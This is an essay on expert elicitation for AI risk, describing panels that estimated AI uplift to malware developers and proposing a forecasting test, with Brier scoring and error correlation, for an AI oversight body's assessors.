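Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked specialists in cybersecurity and AI how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware. The participants included staff from Cisco, the US cybersecurity agency and the AI Security Institute.

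Murray and colleagues chose five hacking puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each puzzle, the specialists had to suppose that it was the hardest one the model could reliably solve, then estimate the criminals' chance of success. They were told to assume that this chance was 25% without AI. They had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss the answers and two and a half to revise them.

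They worked in two separate groups, which moved apart. These are the estimates for the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours.

| Group | Estimates before discussion | Estimates after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The estimates converged within each group, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development is much messier than a puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Anyone who heard only one group would have seen specialists in close agreement, but on a figure that depended on the group.

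Five people are too few to prove much, and the optimists may have ended up together by chance. The criminal group was imaginary, so nobody can score the answers, and without scores nobody can tell whether the people who changed their answers were learning from their colleagues or deferring to them.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a larger exercise, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates over two rounds. One model of a ransomware attack had ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so a complete set of estimates would have required 50 from each expert, with ranges and reasons. The process takes weeks or months, and the researchers dropped some factors to shorten it.

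Some researchers try to save this time by using AI models as the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines a human panel with a simulated one, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests language models as substitutes for people. If the models' errors correlate at 0.77, nine models are equivalent to only 1.26 independent judges, so they would add little independence.

### A test an oversight body could run

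An AI oversight body could adapt IDEA to find out whether its outside recruits judge models independently. No such body seems to have published a test like this, but it would need little more than a spreadsheet and someone to run it:

1. The coordinator writes questions that will have clear answers within a few months. One might be whether outside researchers will publish a way round a new model's biological safeguards within 90 days. Some questions should come from each recruit's own field.
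2. Before any meeting about the model, each assessor privately records a probability and a short reason.
3. The assessors discuss the question, then privately record a second probability.
4. When the answer is known, the coordinator scores both estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.
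5. The coordinator calculates how strongly each pair's errors correlate across all the questions. The pairs fall into three groups: two insiders, two recruits from the same field, and people from different fields.

A high correlation between two assessors' errors means little on its own. Suppose both give a 70% chance to each of ten events, and seven of the events happen. Their forecasts were well calibrated, yet their errors are identical on every question and correlate at 1, because luck affected both equally. The coordinator should therefore compare mixed pairs with pairs of insiders on the same questions, and calculate correlations separately for events that happened and events that didn't, much as Hanea and colleagues did.

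| Errors of recruits and insiders before discussion | After discussion | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| As correlated as two insiders' errors | Little change | Recruitment added little independence |
| Less correlated, with good scores | Little change | The recruits contribute something of their own |
| Less correlated, with poor scores | Little change | The recruits mostly add noise |
| Less correlated | More correlated, with better scores | The recruits learned from the insiders, or sensibly deferred |
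| Less correlated | More correlated, with the same or worse scores | The recruits gave way without good reason |

Poor scores alone are not a reason to ignore recruits, since less accurate outsiders can still improve the average.

### Telling deference from learning

Checking whether accuracy rose along with the correlation is useful, but the coordinator should also score the panel's average, because the recruits' own scores can mislead. Suppose that in the earlier panel of six insiders and three outsiders, an insider's typical error is 10 points and an outsider's is 13. Before discussion, the panel's average is typically off by 7.4 points. If the outsiders then adopt the insiders' average, their own typical error falls from 13 points to 8.2, and they appear to have learned a lot. But the panel's error rises from 7.4 points to 8.2, because it has lost the outsiders' separate opinions.

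An oversight body can also look at when its members move towards the insiders' views. If a virologist moves 40% of the way when the insiders turn out to be closer to the truth, and only 10% when they don't, the virologist is probably judging their arguments. If the figure is 40% in both cases, the virologist is more likely to be deferring to their status. Movement on questions about viruses deserves particular attention, since the insiders have less to teach a virologist about them.

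The oversight body could also skip the discussion on a random third of the questions and just ask for a second estimate. Those questions would serve as the control group that the earlier studies lacked.

### How many questions are enough?

For errors that roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of a correlation r measured on n questions is about

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

With 30 resolved questions and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.75/5.39, or about 0.14, and the 95% range runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. In the nine-member example, the insiders' errors correlated at 0.6 with each other and at 0.2 with the outsiders'. Both figures lie within that range, so one pair of assessors and 30 questions can't reliably distinguish a useful recruit from a redundant one. Halving the standard error would take about 117 questions.

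Averaging over the 18 mixed pairs formed by six insiders and three outsiders helps, but much less than averaging over 18 independent pairs would, because all the pairs are drawn from the same nine people answering the same 30 questions. Comparing results before and after is more reliable because the people and questions stay the same, so much of the luck cancels out.

The 30 questions provide even less information if they are related. If 20 of them depend on whether models improve faster than expected, one surprise could decide most of the result, as it did for the AI questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Cooke's calibration score has the same weakness, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

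### Obstacles and costs

A body that reviewed ten models a year and asked three questions about each would take a year to collect 30 answers. It could start sooner by asking about results it already has. The AI Security Institute, for example, has not published everything it found, so new staff could estimate how often an earlier model completed an attack or how long a safeguard lasted. The insiders who ran those tests know the answers, but the institute could swap unpublished results with its American counterpart and ask them to estimate those instead.

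These questions cover only what becomes known within months, so they would not settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The test would be most informative about the intermediate steps toward one, such as whether a protocol that looks dangerous on paper works in a laboratory.

Secrecy causes other problems. A company may never disclose that an attack succeeded, which would leave the question unanswered or, worse, answered wrongly. Security rules may also stop some assessors from seeing evidence that others use. The coordinator could not then tell whether their errors differed because of their training or because they had read different documents.

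In a small team, everyone will guess which published figures belong to the only seismologist, even if names are left out. Participants in Hemming's study used code names, which would give less protection in an office of 20 people. Managers could promise not to use the scores in appraisals, or give the records to someone outside the line of management. Without such protection, recruits might play safe and give as their first estimate whatever they expect the insiders to say. People who share an office may also discuss a model before anyone asks for an estimate, so the coordinator has to ask early.

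Participants also drop out. In Hemming's study, 18 of the 76 participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they were too busy. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered everything. An oversight body can require its own staff to take part, but if one of three outside recruits leaves, the body loses a third of its evidence about outside recruits.

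The work takes little time compared with a full risk model. If an assessor spends 20 minutes considering each question alone, ten discussing it and five revising their judgement, 30 questions take 17.5 hours. Nine assessors would need about 158 hours in total, or roughly four weeks of one person's work, spread over a year. The coordinator would also need time to write the questions and establish the answers. Murray and colleagues allowed less than half as long for each question and considered it too short.
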